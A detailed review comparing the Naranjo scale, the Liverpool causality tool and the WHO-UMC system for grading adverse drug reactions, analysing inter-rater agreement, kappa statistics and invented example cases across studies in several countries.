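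### Why almost nothing was "definite"

Across both sets, the assessors gave 560 Naranjo grades. Only 12 were "definite" and one was "unlikely", the Liverpool paper's name for "doubtful". The other 547, or 98%, fell into the two middle categories.

The scoring makes this hard to avoid. Without a rechallenge, a placebo test or a blood level, a case can reach the 9 points needed for "definite" only if the patient has had a similar reaction before. Otherwise the highest possible total is 8. Doctors who suspect a drug often stop it without trying a different dose first, which lowers that maximum to 7.

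Missing answers are common. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions recorded at a children's hospital. For four of the ten questions, the answer was "unknown" more than 85% of the time. Some of the questions may add little even when assessors can answer them. In Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues' *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm* (2018), one physician scored 1,579 suspected reactions in Japanese inpatients. A shortened, five-component version of the scale did well at identifying the events that two physicians had accepted as drug reactions.

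The Liverpool investigators found the ceiling hardest to accept in children receiving chemotherapy. Some had repeated episodes of febrile neutropenia, a fever with a very low count of the white blood cells that fight infection. The investigators all thought the drugs were definitely responsible, but the Naranjo totals did not reach 9.

For example, suppose a child's white cells fall after a second course of chemotherapy, as they did after the first, and later recover. The case scores 1 for earlier reports, 2 for timing, 1 for recovery, 1 for the similar reaction in the past and 1 for the blood test, which makes 6. If the assessor can rule out every other cause, the total rises to 8, which is still "probable". It reaches 10 only if the assessor also counts the second course as a rechallenge. The scale has a separate question about past reactions, worth one point instead of two, and it isn't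 obvious which question covers a repeated course of treatment.

### Building the Liverpool tool

The investigators decided to write their own method, starting with the cases they had disagreed on. They picked out cases in which grades were more than one category apart, or in which close to half of the assessors differed from the rest by one category. They then identified the Naranjo questions responsible for the disagreements and went through all ten questions at a consensus meeting.

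| Naranjo question | What the Liverpool investigators did with it |
|---|---|
| Earlier reports of the reaction | Kept it |
| Timing | Reworded it |
| Improvement after stopping the drug | Reworded it, and added a question for events that leave lasting damage |
| Return on rechallenge; effect of dose | Combined the two |
| Alternative causes | Asked how likely another cause is, with "unsure" as a possible answer |
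| Placebo | Dropped it, because placebos are rare outside clinical trials |
| Toxic blood level; objective evidence | Asked for objective evidence of how the drug caused the reaction |
| Similar reaction in the past | Limited it to the same drug, and gave it the same weight as a positive rechallenge |

Naranjo and colleagues had asked whether other causes "could" have produced the event. There nearly always are such causes when a child is sick, so Gallagher and colleagues thought it was difficult to answer "no". The new question is how likely another cause is, which makes more sense clinically but still requires judgement. The Liverpool investigators suspected that their remaining disagreements came mostly from this kind of uncertainty, which assessors with different training resolve differently.

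They also replaced the points with a flowchart, in which each answer leads to another question or to a category. Gallagher and colleagues argued that a scoring system needs evidence for every weight, ideally from a setting like the one where people will use it, whereas a series of sound yes/no decisions should work almost anywhere. This argument is only partly convincing, because a flowchart also gives some answers more influence than others. For example, treating a past reaction as equal to a rechallenge gives the two the same weight.

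A flowchart can also turn a small disagreement into a large difference in grade, because one different answer can send two assessors down separate branches. On the Naranjo scale, one different answer changes the total by at most three points and often leaves the category unchanged.

The first version produced far too many "definite" grades. On 20 new cases the seven assessors chose "definite" 119 times out of 140 (85%), because some branches led to that grade without requiring a rechallenge or an earlier reaction to the same drug. Kappa was 0.51, but its confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 0.82. With so many grades in one category, the assessors would have agreed on about 74% of the cases by chance.

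After the investigators changed the branches, the share of "definite" grades fell to 10% in ten children's cases and 13% in ten cases from an adult hospital. Agreement also fell, to a kappa of 0.27 for the children and 0.13 for the adults. The interval for the adults (−0.14 to 0.38) included chance level. Ten cases are too few to measure agreement well, but these kappas imply raw agreement of just under 60%, compared with about 87% for the first version. The earlier agreement therefore seems to have depended heavily on the assessors giving nearly every case the same grade.

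The investigators revised the flowchart once more and stopped when they agreed that it was easy to use and unambiguous and that it gave appropriate grades. They had begun with cases that they considered definite but that the Naranjo scale had not graded as definite, so they were partly aiming for more "definite" grades. The increase in those grades is therefore not independent evidence that the new grades are more accurate.

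### A higher kappa with the same raw agreement

The seven investigators then tested the final version on three sets of cases. They regraded the original 40, graded 37 reports drawn at random from *Annals of Pharmacotherapy*, and graded the 40 new cases with both methods.

| Cases | Method | Possible | Probable | Definite | Global kappa | Extreme disagreement, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
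| Original 40 | Naranjo scale | 36% | 61% | 3% | 0.45 | 0–2.5% |
| Original 40 | Liverpool tool | 22% | 33% | 45% | 0.48 | 5–20% |
| 37 published reports | Liverpool tool | 26% | 53% | 21% | 0.43 | 0–11% |
| New 40 | Naranjo scale | 32% | 66% | 1% | 0.44 | 0–2.5% |
| New 40 | Liverpool tool | 24% | 29% | 48% | 0.60 | 0–7.5% |

The Liverpool tool and the Naranjo scale were about equally reliable on the original cases, even though the investigators had used those cases to design the Liverpool tool. The evidence for the Liverpool tool comes from the new cases, where its kappa was 0.60 and the Naranjo scale's was 0.44.

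The assessors did not, however, agree on noticeably more of those cases. Averaged over the 21 pairs, raw agreement was 74% with the Naranjo scale and 75% with the Liverpool tool. The difference is in chance agreement. The Naranjo grades fell almost entirely into two categories, which gives a chance agreement of about 0.54. The Liverpool grades were spread over three, which brings it down to about 0.37:

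Naranjo scale: (0.74 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.44

Liverpool tool: (0.75 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.60

Gallagher and colleagues noticed this and argued that the Naranjo scale's raw agreement was misleadingly high. They have a point, since agreeing on three-quarters of the cases is harder when assessors regularly use three grades. The Liverpool tool separated the cases more finely without reducing agreement. But for a doctor who wants to know how often a colleague would reach the same grade, the two methods were about the same.

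On the original cases, raw agreement fell from a little over 70% with the Naranjo scale to about 67% with the Liverpool tool, and the disagreements were wider. With the Naranjo scale, 17 of the 21 pairs of assessors had no extreme disagreements, meaning grades at least two steps apart, and the other four pairs had one each. With the Liverpool tool, every pair had some. The average was about 9% of cases, and the rate for one pair was 20%, or eight of the 40 children.

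Gallagher and colleagues replied that extreme disagreement is artificially rare on the Naranjo scale because assessors hardly ever use "definite". The data support this. If assessors had assigned grades at random in the proportions seen on the original cases, extreme disagreement would have occurred in about 2% of cases with the Naranjo scale and 20% with the Liverpool tool. The Naranjo scale's low figure is therefore weak evidence of the assessors' skill. The Liverpool tool's extreme disagreements are still real, and are a drawback of using the top category more often. On the new cases, their average rate fell to about 2%.

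The kappa for the Liverpool tool also rose between the two sets, from 0.48 to 0.60, while the kappa for the Naranjo scale did not change. Gallagher and colleagues suggested that the assessors had become more experienced with the new tool, but they listed the rise among the study's limitations as unexplained. The grade counts fit their suggestion, since the assessors' grading habits apparently converged. The number of "definite" grades ranged from 10 to 22 across assessors on the original cases, but only from 17 to 23 on the new ones.

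People who have spent months arguing together over the wording of a flowchart will know better than a stranger what each question is supposed to mean. Gallagher and colleagues acknowledged the danger of "group-think" and asked other investigators to test the tool. Agreement has been lower elsewhere, and Mouton and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.27 in Cape Town.

The Liverpool assessors agreed much less closely on the 37 published reports, with a kappa of 0.43, than on the new hospital cases. This complicates the explanation that journal cases were easier to grade in Toronto because their authors had written them up fully. Kappa may have been lower because five of the seven assessors worked with children and the reports were about adults. The Liverpool assessors also used a different method from the Toronto assessors. Even so, a well-written case report evidently doesn't guarantee close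 agreement.

The biggest difference between the two methods was in the grades themselves. For the original 40 children, "definite" rose from 3% of grades with the Naranjo scale to 45% with the new tool, although the same seven people were judging the same files. Gallagher and colleagues attributed the large share to the many children with cancer who had been through repeated courses of chemotherapy, since the new tool counts an earlier reaction to the same drug as a rechallenge. A survey that counted only "definite" reactions would have found far more of them with the new tool than with the Naranjo scale.

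### Retests in other settings

Gallagher and colleagues cited several earlier papers by other researchers that questioned the Naranjo scale's reliability, including a 2005 study in which four assessors judged 142 suspected reactions in intensive care. The scale's question about alternative causes is seldom easy to answer there, because the patients are very ill and usually receive many drugs at once.

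*Evaluation of Naranjo Adverse Drug Reactions Probability Scale in causality assessment* (2008) compared the Naranjo scale with the standard scale for drug-induced liver injury, which is complex and hard to use in daily practice. The Naranjo scale is a simpler alternative, but nobody had specifically evaluated it for this purpose. LiverTox cautions that it was designed for drug reactions of every kind, not specifically for those affecting the liver. For example, any abnormal liver test earns the point for objective evidence, even though it confirms the injury without showing its cause.

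The 1985 study by Louik and colleagues is more relevant to scored or rule-based methods in general than to the Naranjo scale. Its assessors agreed poorly with or without an algorithm. Severity made no difference to their agreement in either round, even though doctors tend to investigate and document serious reactions more fully. Louik and colleagues concluded that routine use of such algorithms in drug surveillance was unlikely to help. Fifty cases from one programme can't support so strong a conclusion, although they were a random sample of the ordinary reports that such a programme has to grade.

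Agreement on the Naranjo scale was also low at a 104-bed public hospital in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues asked four assessors to grade 44 cases with ten methods. One assessor was a hospital pharmacist with eight years' experience in drug safety, and the other three were final-year pharmacy students who had 12 hours of training beforehand. Kappa across the four assessors was 0.20 for the Naranjo scale (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.39).

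Each student agreed with the pharmacist better than the overall kappa of 0.20 suggests, with kappas of 0.29, 0.39 and 0.41. The study used Light's kappa, which is usually the average across all pairs of assessors, of which there were six. If the 0.20 was calculated that way, the three pairs of students must have averaged only about 0.04. It would be strange for students to agree moderately well with the pharmacist and hardly at all with one another, so the 0.20 may partly reflect how the researchers calculated it. The kappas with the pharmacist are still lower than most of those in Liverpool.

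The sample was also smaller than it looks, because the 44 cases came from only 24 reports. The researchers counted each combination of drug and symptom separately, so a man with viral meningitis who developed a rash while taking three drugs supplied three cases. An assessor who misjudged his rash could easily have made the same mistake in all three.

Inexperience probably lowered agreement in Brazil, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same four people reached 0.36 with the WHO-UMC system. However, the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap widely, and the study is too small to show that either is more reliable.

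## The WHO-UMC system and the Liverpool tool compared in Cape Town

The São Paulo assessors agreed with each other better when using the WHO-UMC system than when using the Naranjo scale, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Mouton and colleagues published a better-designed comparison in the same month, February 2017. They were surveying drug reactions among adults admitted to four South African hospitals, and wanted to know whether the WHO-UMC system or the Liverpool tool would help their staff grade cases more consistently.

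There were reasons to expect the Liverpool tool to do better. Global introspection leaves assessors to decide which evidence counts and how much. Michael Kramer, who had developed his own algorithm, complained in 1986 that global introspection was "neither reproducible, valid, nor accountable". In Toronto, agreement had risen sharply when assessors moved from written definitions to scored questions.

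### One reading per case

In the Cape Town study, no assessor graded a case twice, which avoided the practice effects that had complicated the Toronto comparison. The four assessors were an internist, a clinical pharmacologist and two clinical pharmacists. For each of the 48 cases, two assessors chosen at random used the WHO-UMC system and the other two used the Liverpool tool, so each method produced 96 grades.

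The drawback is that different people applied the two methods to each case. If two assessors who tend to agree were paired by chance more often on one method, that method would look more reliable. The internist and the pharmacologist, whom the paper calls the clinicians, used the Liverpool tool together on ten cases and the WHO-UMC system on six. They agreed well with each other under both methods, so this imbalance probably made the Liverpool tool look more reliable.

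The cases came from 289 admissions that a screening tool had flagged out of 1,951. The researchers took only one admission per patient and one suspected drug per admission, so no patient could be counted several times, as the man with the rash was in São Paulo. The assessors practised on ten other cases, then read standardised case summaries in random order and could not discuss them. They marked their route through the flowchart so the researchers could see where two assessors diverged.

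If an assessor got stuck in the flowchart or could not choose between two categories, the researchers recorded the case as "unassessable". They also asked the assessors not to use the WHO-UMC category "conditional", so each method had five grades.

### Lower agreement with the flowchart

| Measure (95% confidence interval) | WHO-UMC system | Liverpool tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 34 of 48 cases (71%) | 22 of 48 cases (46%) |
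| Extreme disagreement | 3 of 48 cases (6%) | 7 of 48 cases (15%) |
| Kappa | 0.61 (0.43–0.80) | 0.27 (0.07–0.46) |
| Weighted kappa | 0.73 (0.57–0.91) | 0.45 (0.25–0.67) |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.86 (0.74–0.92) | 0.61 (0.39–0.77) |

The WHO-UMC system did better on every measure, but the intervals are wide, and the two for kappa overlap slightly. Exact agreement was 25 percentage points higher with the WHO-UMC system, with an interval from 2.5 to 47. These assessors were probably less consistent with the Liverpool tool, but the gap could be small or very large.

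The grade totals from Cape Town imply similar chance agreement for both methods, about 0.26 with the WHO-UMC system and 0.28 with the Liverpool tool, so the difference in kappa reflects how often two assessors gave the same grade. By contrast, when the Liverpool investigators tested their own tool, its higher kappa came almost entirely from lower chance agreement.

In all three extreme disagreements with the WHO-UMC system and five of the seven with the Liverpool tool, one assessor called the case unassessable and the other graded it. In the remaining two, one assessor chose "probable" and the other "unlikely".

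The intraclass correlation of 0.86 is high partly because the cases varied so much. The screening tool was broad, and about a third of the grades with either method were "unlikely". The sample therefore ranged from clear drug reactions to events that probably had nothing to do with the drug. This variety doesn't bias the comparison, because both methods were applied to the same cases. But the correlation would probably be lower if every case were "possible" or "probable".

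The results for individual pairs rest on very few cases:

| Assessors | Agreed, WHO-UMC system | Agreed, Liverpool tool |
|---|---|---|
| Internist and pharmacologist | 6 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Internist and pharmacist A | 7 of 7 | 2 of 8 |
| Internist and pharmacist B | 4 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
| Pharmacologist and pharmacist A | 5 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| Pharmacologist and pharmacist B | 6 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Pharmacist A and pharmacist B | 6 of 10 | 2 of 6 |

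Pairwise kappas ranged from 0.33 to 1.0 with the WHO-UMC system and from 0.09 to 0.71 with the Liverpool tool. The two perfect kappas come from only six and seven cases, and two people who agree on only 60% of cases in the long run would still match on six in a row about one time in twenty. The overall figures are therefore more reliable than any row of this table. Still, the clinicians agreed well with each other when using the Liverpool tool, while the other five pairs together matched on only 14 of 38 cases.

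### Two questions that called for judgement

Mouton and colleagues used the marked routes to compare answers question by question, and two questions stood out. The first asks how likely it is that an underlying disease caused the event, with "low" and "high/unsure" as the possible answers. Assessors who answer "high/unsure" go on to the second, which asks for objective evidence supporting the mechanism by which the drug would have caused the reaction.

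| | Internist | Pharmacologist | Pharmacist A | Pharmacist B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "low" on underlying disease | 9 of 15 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Answered "yes" on objective evidence | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 13 |

The odds of answering "low" were about five times as high for clinicians as for pharmacists (confidence interval 1.6 to 16). The Toronto group had found a similar split between professions on their question about alternative causes.

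With only two people in each group, though, it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the profession or from one person. Most of the gap on underlying disease comes from pharmacist B, who answered "low" only once, while pharmacist A was much closer to the clinicians. On objective evidence, pharmacist A was the outlier, and pharmacist B answered much as the clinicians did. The two pharmacists differed from each other at least as much as they differed from the clinicians.

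According to a note on the flowchart, objective evidence includes a toxic drug level or a laboratory test of the causal mechanism. A test that only confirms the reaction does not count. For example, a low blood sugar reading confirms that a patient on insulin has hypoglycaemia, but doesn't show that insulin caused it.

These answers largely determine the grade. An assessor who answers "high/unsure" and then finds no objective evidence arrives at "possible". One who answers "low", or who finds objective evidence, usually arrives at "probable". Pharmacist A's answers therefore led mostly to "probable" and pharmacist B's mostly to "possible". But each pharmacist had leaned the same way with the WHO-UMC system, so the flowchart may have revealed an existing difference in judgement.

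Hutchinson and colleagues found a comparable pattern in 1983, when they traced two assessors' decisions through the Kramer algorithm. According to Mouton and colleagues, steps that required subjective judgement led to disagreement more often than factual steps.

The two questions don't explain all the disagreement in Cape Town. The flowchart opens by asking whether the assessor suspects a drug reaction, and a "no" leads directly to "unlikely". This path accounts for 31 of the 96 Liverpool grades. In 14 of the 26 cases where the assessors disagreed, exactly one of them had chosen "unlikely", so about half of the disagreements seem to have begun at the opening question. This question is close to global introspection, because it asks for an overall suspicion before the assessor has broken down any of the evidence.

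The researchers' main test was poorly suited to catching this because it compared how often each assessor gave each answer. All four said "no" to the opening question at broadly similar rates, but not always about the same patients. A second check compared the two assessors' answers case by case, and it still found the least agreement on the question about underlying disease, among the questions with enough answers to judge.

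### Evidence that the flowchart skips

An assessor using a flowchart answers only the questions on their route. In the Liverpool tool, the question about rechallenge comes after a "low" answer on underlying disease. An assessor who is unsure about the disease takes a different branch and never reaches the rechallenge question, as other researchers had pointed out in 2013.

Suppose the invented patient took the antibiotic again and the rash came back. Using the Liverpool tool, one assessor thinks a virus is an unlikely cause, reaches the rechallenge question, answers "yes" and grades the case "definite". Another is unsure about the virus, finds no objective evidence of a mechanism and grades it "possible". Their grades are two categories apart because of a doubt that the returning rash should have largely removed. With the WHO-UMC system, both could take the rechallenge into account when judging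 whether a virus was the cause.

In Cape Town, 59 assessments with the Liverpool tool went past the opening question, and 35 of these never reached the question about rechallenge. Mouton and colleagues suggest this loss of information as a possible reason for the tool's lower agreement. It was probably a minor reason in this sample, because only one of the 24 assessments that did reach the question recorded a positive rechallenge. If the skipped cases were similar, the flowchart discarded very little evidence of this kind.

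The branches had a clearer effect on the top grade, since the Liverpool tool requires either a positive rechallenge or an earlier reaction to the same drug in the same patient for "definite". Routine records seldom contain either. All four assessors independently reported that the tool led them to "probable" when they felt a case was definite. In three cases, including one of liver injury from the tuberculosis drug isoniazid, the grades differed only between methods, with both people using the WHO-UMC system choosing "definite" and both people using the Liverpool tool choosing "probable".

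The assessors also met situations that the flowchart did not cover, which two people can resolve in different ways. It was unclear what to do if the patient had died, if doctors had continued a drug that they could have stopped, or if two drugs might have caused the reaction together.

At least one research group had already altered the tool, for a 2014 genetic study of pancreatitis caused by one class of drugs. The group removed the question about objective evidence, reworded the question about underlying disease, and swapped that question with the one about rechallenge. The new order would stop a doubtful assessor from missing a positive rechallenge. However, the group did not explain the changes or test whether the new version was valid.

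### Why the result differed from Liverpool's

On their new cases, Gallagher and colleagues had reached a kappa of 0.60 with the Liverpool tool, and the confidence interval (0.54 to 0.67) does not overlap with Cape Town's. Familiarity is an obvious explanation, since the Liverpool investigators wrote the flowchart, while the Cape Town assessors had never seen it before their ten practice cases. The Cape Town assessors did all know global introspection, though not necessarily in its WHO-UMC form. They also worked in the same department and may have come to weigh evidence in similar ways, which would help agreement more with the WHO-UMC system, because it leaves the weighing to the assessor.

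The patients also differed from those in Liverpool. They were adults, and the survey excluded cancer wards, so it would have included few of the repeated reactions to chemotherapy that were common in Liverpool. Half of the patients had HIV, and antiretrovirals were the suspected drugs in 18 of the 48 cases. Since either HIV or its treatment could have been the cause, the question about underlying disease must often have been difficult to answer.

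Finally, the Cape Town assessors had only summaries from a database, and the researchers did not fill gaps from other sources. The assessors marked cases as unassessable more often with the WHO-UMC system (13 grades) than with the Liverpool tool (7), although missing facts might be expected to block a flowchart more than an overall judgement. The flowchart may have led them to give an answer even when they were unsure. Some said they had chosen one option when the truth seemed to lie between two.

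These differences mean that the Cape Town study tested the Liverpool tool with beginners, who would also be its first users in most hospitals. The São Paulo assessors were beginners too, and *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* reports a kappa of 0.29 (0.17 to 0.43) for their use of the tool, almost the same as in Cape Town. Both values are well below the developers' 0.60. The evidence that the WHO-UMC system is more reliable than the Liverpool tool is weaker, because the difference between them in São Paulo was small.

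### Other tests of the WHO-UMC system

The WHO-UMC system has performed better in some settings than in others. In *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions detected in a Brazilian public hospital*, three health professionals graded 90 reactions in 64 patients. In Sharma, Gupta and Reddy's *Inter-rater and intra-rater agreement in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, three assessors in Pune, India, graded 200 reports. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among three experts on reports from the US Food and Drug Administration because they needed a human standard for testing language models.

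| Study | Assessors | Grades per assessor | Kappa, WHO-UMC system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions detected in a Brazilian public hospital* | 3 | 90 | "Slight", from 0.10 |
| *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* | 4, including 3 students | 44 | 0.36 (0.10–0.53) |
| Mouton and colleagues | 4, two per case | About 24 | 0.61 (0.43–0.80) |
| Ha and colleagues | 3 | 337 | 0.76 |
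| Sharma and colleagues | 3 | 200 | 0.89 |

The lowest result, from the Brazilian university hospital, has a misprint in its published range of 0.10 to 1.18, since kappa cannot exceed 1. The upper figure was possibly meant to be 0.18, which would fit the word "slight".

The highest kappa for the WHO-UMC system, 0.89 in Pune, is also surprising, because it requires the assessors to have agreed on about 95% of cases. About 73% of the grades were "possible" and 23% were "probable", so they would have matched by chance on nearly 59%. Their kappa with the Naranjo scale was 0.95, which implies agreement on about 98%, more than any pair in Toronto reached. A group with settled conventions for ordinary reports could agree this often, but no other team has come close with either method. The Pune assessors took 8 minutes per case with the WHO-UMC system and 14 with the Naranjo scale.

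The reports used by Ha and colleagues were in some ways easier to assess than a hospital file. The researchers accepted only reports with complete start and end dates for every drug. The 337 grades covered 55 reports, most of which listed several drugs, and the experts judged 61% of the drugs "unlikely" causes. Judging a drug that the patient happened to be taking "unlikely" is often simpler than deciding between "possible" and "probable".

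Studies in which assessors used both the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale don't consistently show better agreement with either one. According to Mouton and colleagues, *An Investigation of Disagreement in Causality Assessment of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Danjuma, Green and colleagues, 2011) found similar agreement with each. In Mumbai, *Evaluation of inter-rater agreement between three causality assessment methods used in pharmacovigilance* (2016) also tested the European ABO system. Raw agreement was highest with the Naranjo scale, at 314 of 401 cases (78%). But nearly all the Naranjo grades were "possible" or "probable", while the WHO-UMC grades were spread over three categories, so assessors were more likely to agree by chance when using the Naranjo scale.

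Agreement between assessors using the WHO-UMC system varies so widely, from "slight" to 0.89, that its reliability must depend on who uses it and which files they read.

### Whether training helps

If much of the disagreement comes from assessors reading the questions differently, teaching them a common reading should help. Conroy, Kirkham and colleagues (2015) tested this in *A pilot randomised controlled trial to assess the utility of an e-learning package*. They randomly assigned 57 junior doctors specialising in children's medicine to either an online course of about an hour, with five worked examples, or no training. Everyone then graded the same 20 cases with the Liverpool tool.

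The trained group matched an expert panel's grades on an average of 9.2 of the 20 cases, and the untrained group on 7.9. Random guessing among the four categories would average 5. The difference of 1.3 cases has a confidence interval from −0.3 to 3.0, so the result is consistent with both no benefit and the two-case improvement that the researchers considered the smallest worth having. Only 35 trainees finished the trial, too few to tell which is right. Senior trainees did no better than junior ones.

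The trial measured whether trainees matched the panel, not whether they agreed with one another. Two trainees who each get nine cases right may get different cases right. The trial also checked their routes through the flowchart. The best trainee gave the panel's grade in 13 cases, but nobody reached it by the panel's route in more than 8, so assessors can evidently agree on a grade while disagreeing about the facts behind it. One trainee complained that the question about previous illness was unclear, especially for patients who had just had surgery. The same question divided the Cape Town assessors.

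Discussion among the assessors may improve agreement more than a training course does. In the study by Ha and colleagues, three experts began with a pilot of 46 grades and missed their target, a kappa of at least 0.50 with no case graded three different ways. They discussed their disagreements, agreed on how to interpret the WHO-UMC criteria and ran a second pilot on new reports. Kappa was 0.64 in the second pilot and 0.76 in the main study.

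This result is encouraging, but there was no control group. Each pilot covered only five reports, and the second five may have been easier. The experts also used their own conventions, so a fourth person with only the published definitions might not grade the same way. To find out how much discussion contributes, researchers would have to randomly assign some groups of assessors to discuss their disagreements and others not to, then give all the groups the same new cases.

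## When two scales grade the same case differently

The assessors in Pune agreed almost perfectly with one another on each scale. We can't infer from this that a case they called "probable" on the Naranjo scale would also be "probable" under the WHO-UMC definitions, because even a very consistent assessor can give the same case different grades on the two scales.

### One case, two grades

Another invented patient, an elderly man in hospital with a chest infection, starts on a strong opioid painkiller. The next day he is confused, and a nurse confirms this with a bedside test of attention. His doctor halves the dose, and he becomes a little less confused. She then stops the drug, and within two days his confusion is gone. But infections also make old people confused, and his was clearing up over the same few days.

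| Fact | Naranjo points | Place in the WHO-UMC criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids are known to cause confusion | +1 | Minor |
| It began after he took the drug | +2 | The timing is reasonable |
| It cleared when he stopped | +1 | The response is clinically reasonable |
| It eased at a lower dose | +1 | No criterion |
| A test confirmed it | +1 | No separate criterion |
| His infection could also explain it | −1 | Decides the grade |
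| Result | 5, "probable" | "Possible" |

The other four Naranjo questions score 0 because he had never taken an opioid before, and nobody gave him the drug again, tried a placebo or measured its level in his blood.

The official WHO-UMC criteria support "possible", though not in every passage. The table of criteria uses that grade when disease "could also" explain the event, and a comment later in the same document rules out "probable" if there is any confounding underlying disease. The explanatory text, however, reserves "possible" for cases where another explanation is equally likely. An assessor who thinks the infection is a plausible but less likely cause could therefore defend "probable" from the explanatory text but not from the comment. One who thinks the infection is the more likely cause could go down to "unlikely".

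All three of these assessors would give him 5 points on the Naranjo scale. The scale subtracts one point if another cause could have produced the event on its own, so the infection lowers his score by the same amount whether it is a remote possibility or the best explanation. The scale then adds one point because he improved at the lower dose, even though the fading infection could also explain the improvement.

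His 5 points make the reaction "probable", which also conflicts with the first-round definitions of Naranjo and colleagues. Under those definitions, a reaction is "possible" if the patient's disease could explain it, as his could. Shukla, Jhaj and colleagues (2021), in *Agreement between WHO-UMC causality scale and the Naranjo algorithm for causality assessment*, print the definitions beside the score bands as the meaning of each total.

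The two scales would agree if the file held slightly less evidence. The patient would score 4 on the Naranjo scale, which is "possible", if the doctor had stopped the drug at once without trying a lower dose, or if nobody had ever reported confusion with this drug. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre deliberately gives previous knowledge less weight in its scale because drug monitoring is particularly concerned with unexpected reactions.

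The WHO-UMC system can also give the higher rating. Suppose a healthy woman gets headaches after starting a drug that is known to cause them, and they go away when she stops. Nobody looks into other causes, and a headache leaves no objective evidence. Her case scores 4 on the Naranjo scale, which means "possible". Under the WHO-UMC system, an assessor would probably choose "probable", since she has no disease and takes no other drug that would explain the headaches.

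### Nine comparisons, mostly from India

Researchers have compared the two scales on real reports many times, with very different results. They also organised the grading in different ways.

In *A study of agreement between the Naranjo algorithm and WHO-UMC criteria* (Belhekar, Taur and Munshi, 2014), one assessor graded 913 reactions with the WHO-UMC system and then with the Naranjo scale. Shukla and colleagues used separate assessors for 842 reports. A hospital committee used the WHO-UMC system, and two clinical pharmacologists who were not told to match the committee's grades used the Naranjo scale.

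Other studies had assessors agree on a shared grade. In *Comparison of agreement and rational uses* (Mittal, 2015), two pharmacologists graded 200 reports with both scales, discussed their differences and settled on one grade per scale. *An assessment of reported adverse drug reactions in a Tertiary Care Hospital* (Gupta and Kumar, 2018) followed the same procedure with only 21 patients.

*Comparison of different methods for causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (Behera, Das and colleagues, 2018) analysed 230 cases, and according to Shukla and colleagues the same team applied both scales. *A study of agreement between WHO-Uppsala Monitoring Centre criteria, Naranjo algorithm, and Liverpool algorithm* (Sunitha and Parvathy, 2021) covered 172 reports, and *Consistency between Causality Assessments Obtained With Various Scales and Their Agreement* (Rana, Bhadiyadara and colleagues,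 2015) covered 36 reactions in children. Neither paper specifies who graded with which scale. Outside India, two groups of assessors in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, independently evaluated 255 events that health workers had reported to the national regulator.

| Comparison | Reactions or reports | Who graded | Same grade on both scales | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | 21 | Two people, one agreed grade per scale | 14 (67%) | −0.12 |
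| Rana and colleagues | 36 | Not specified | 12 (33%) | 0.01 |
| Shukla and colleagues | 842 | A different team for each scale | At most 34% | 0.05 |
| Belhekar and colleagues | 913 | One person, both scales | About 95% | 0.14 |
| Yogyakarta | 255 | Two independent groups | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Behera and colleagues | 230 | The same team, both scales | Not reported | 0.45 |
| Sunitha and Parvathy | 172 | Not specified | 136 (79%) | 0.51 |
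| Mittal | 200 | Two people, one agreed grade per scale | 176 (88%) | 0.70 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 200 | Three people, both scales | Not reported | 0.94 |

The top figure, 0.94, needs some care because it comes from Shukla and colleagues' report of the study by Sharma and colleagues, whose own abstract describes agreement within each assessor only as "good to very good". Shukla and colleagues also cite a kappa of 0.60 from 59 reactions in a study by Acharya and colleagues, so close agreement has also been found outside Pune and Rohtak, where Mittal worked.

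Yarnold, in *Causality of Adverse Drug Reactions*, found a strong relationship between the scales in 200 Indian cases. This is almost certainly not independent confirmation, because Yarnold reports that 15.2% of the cases graded "probable" on the Naranjo scale were "possible" on the WHO-UMC scale, and Mittal's data give exactly that percentage (24 of 158).

### Totals that limit kappa

Kappa varies more than the share of matching grades would suggest, because lopsided categories affect it so strongly. In the study by Belhekar and colleagues, 99.2% of reactions were "possible" on the Naranjo scale and 93.9% were "possible" under the WHO-UMC system. The two would have matched by chance on about 93% of cases, so matching on about 95% earned a kappa of only 0.14. (The paper counts 45 disagreements. Its category totals require at least 49, which hardly changes the picture.)

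A doctor would have seen the same grade on both scales for roughly 19 patients in 20, though Belhekar and colleagues call this agreement "poor". Kappa was low because the reactions given an unusual grade on one scale were rarely given the matching grade on the other. On the WHO-UMC system, 3.8% of the reactions were "unlikely", while only 0.6% were "doubtful" on the Naranjo scale, whose scoring makes that category hard to reach.

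The children's study had a kappa near zero for another reason. Rana and colleagues graded 35 of the 36 reactions "probable" under the WHO-UMC system and called the last one unclassifiable. On the Naranjo scale 12 were "probable" and 24 "possible". The scales could therefore match on 12 reactions at most, and they did match on 12:

observed agreement = 12/36 ≈ 0.333

chance agreement = (35/36) × (12/36) ≈ 0.324

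kappa = (0.333 − 0.324) / (1 − 0.324) ≈ 0.014

Kappa could not have been higher with those totals. The result shows that almost every reaction got the same grade on one scale but not on the other. It can't show whether the scales would have ranked the children's reactions in the same order. The paper's discussion reverses the Naranjo counts, giving 24 "probable" and 12 "possible", but only the counts above produce the published kappa.

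Gupta and Kumar report a negative kappa, although both scales put more than 80% of their cases in "probable". Their text gives −0.161 and their table gives −0.122, which fits the category totals. A kappa of −0.122 implies that the scales agreed on 14 cases, all "probable". Of the other seven, four were outside "probable" only on the Naranjo scale and three only on the WHO-UMC system. With 21 patients, a couple of different grades would have changed kappa substantially.

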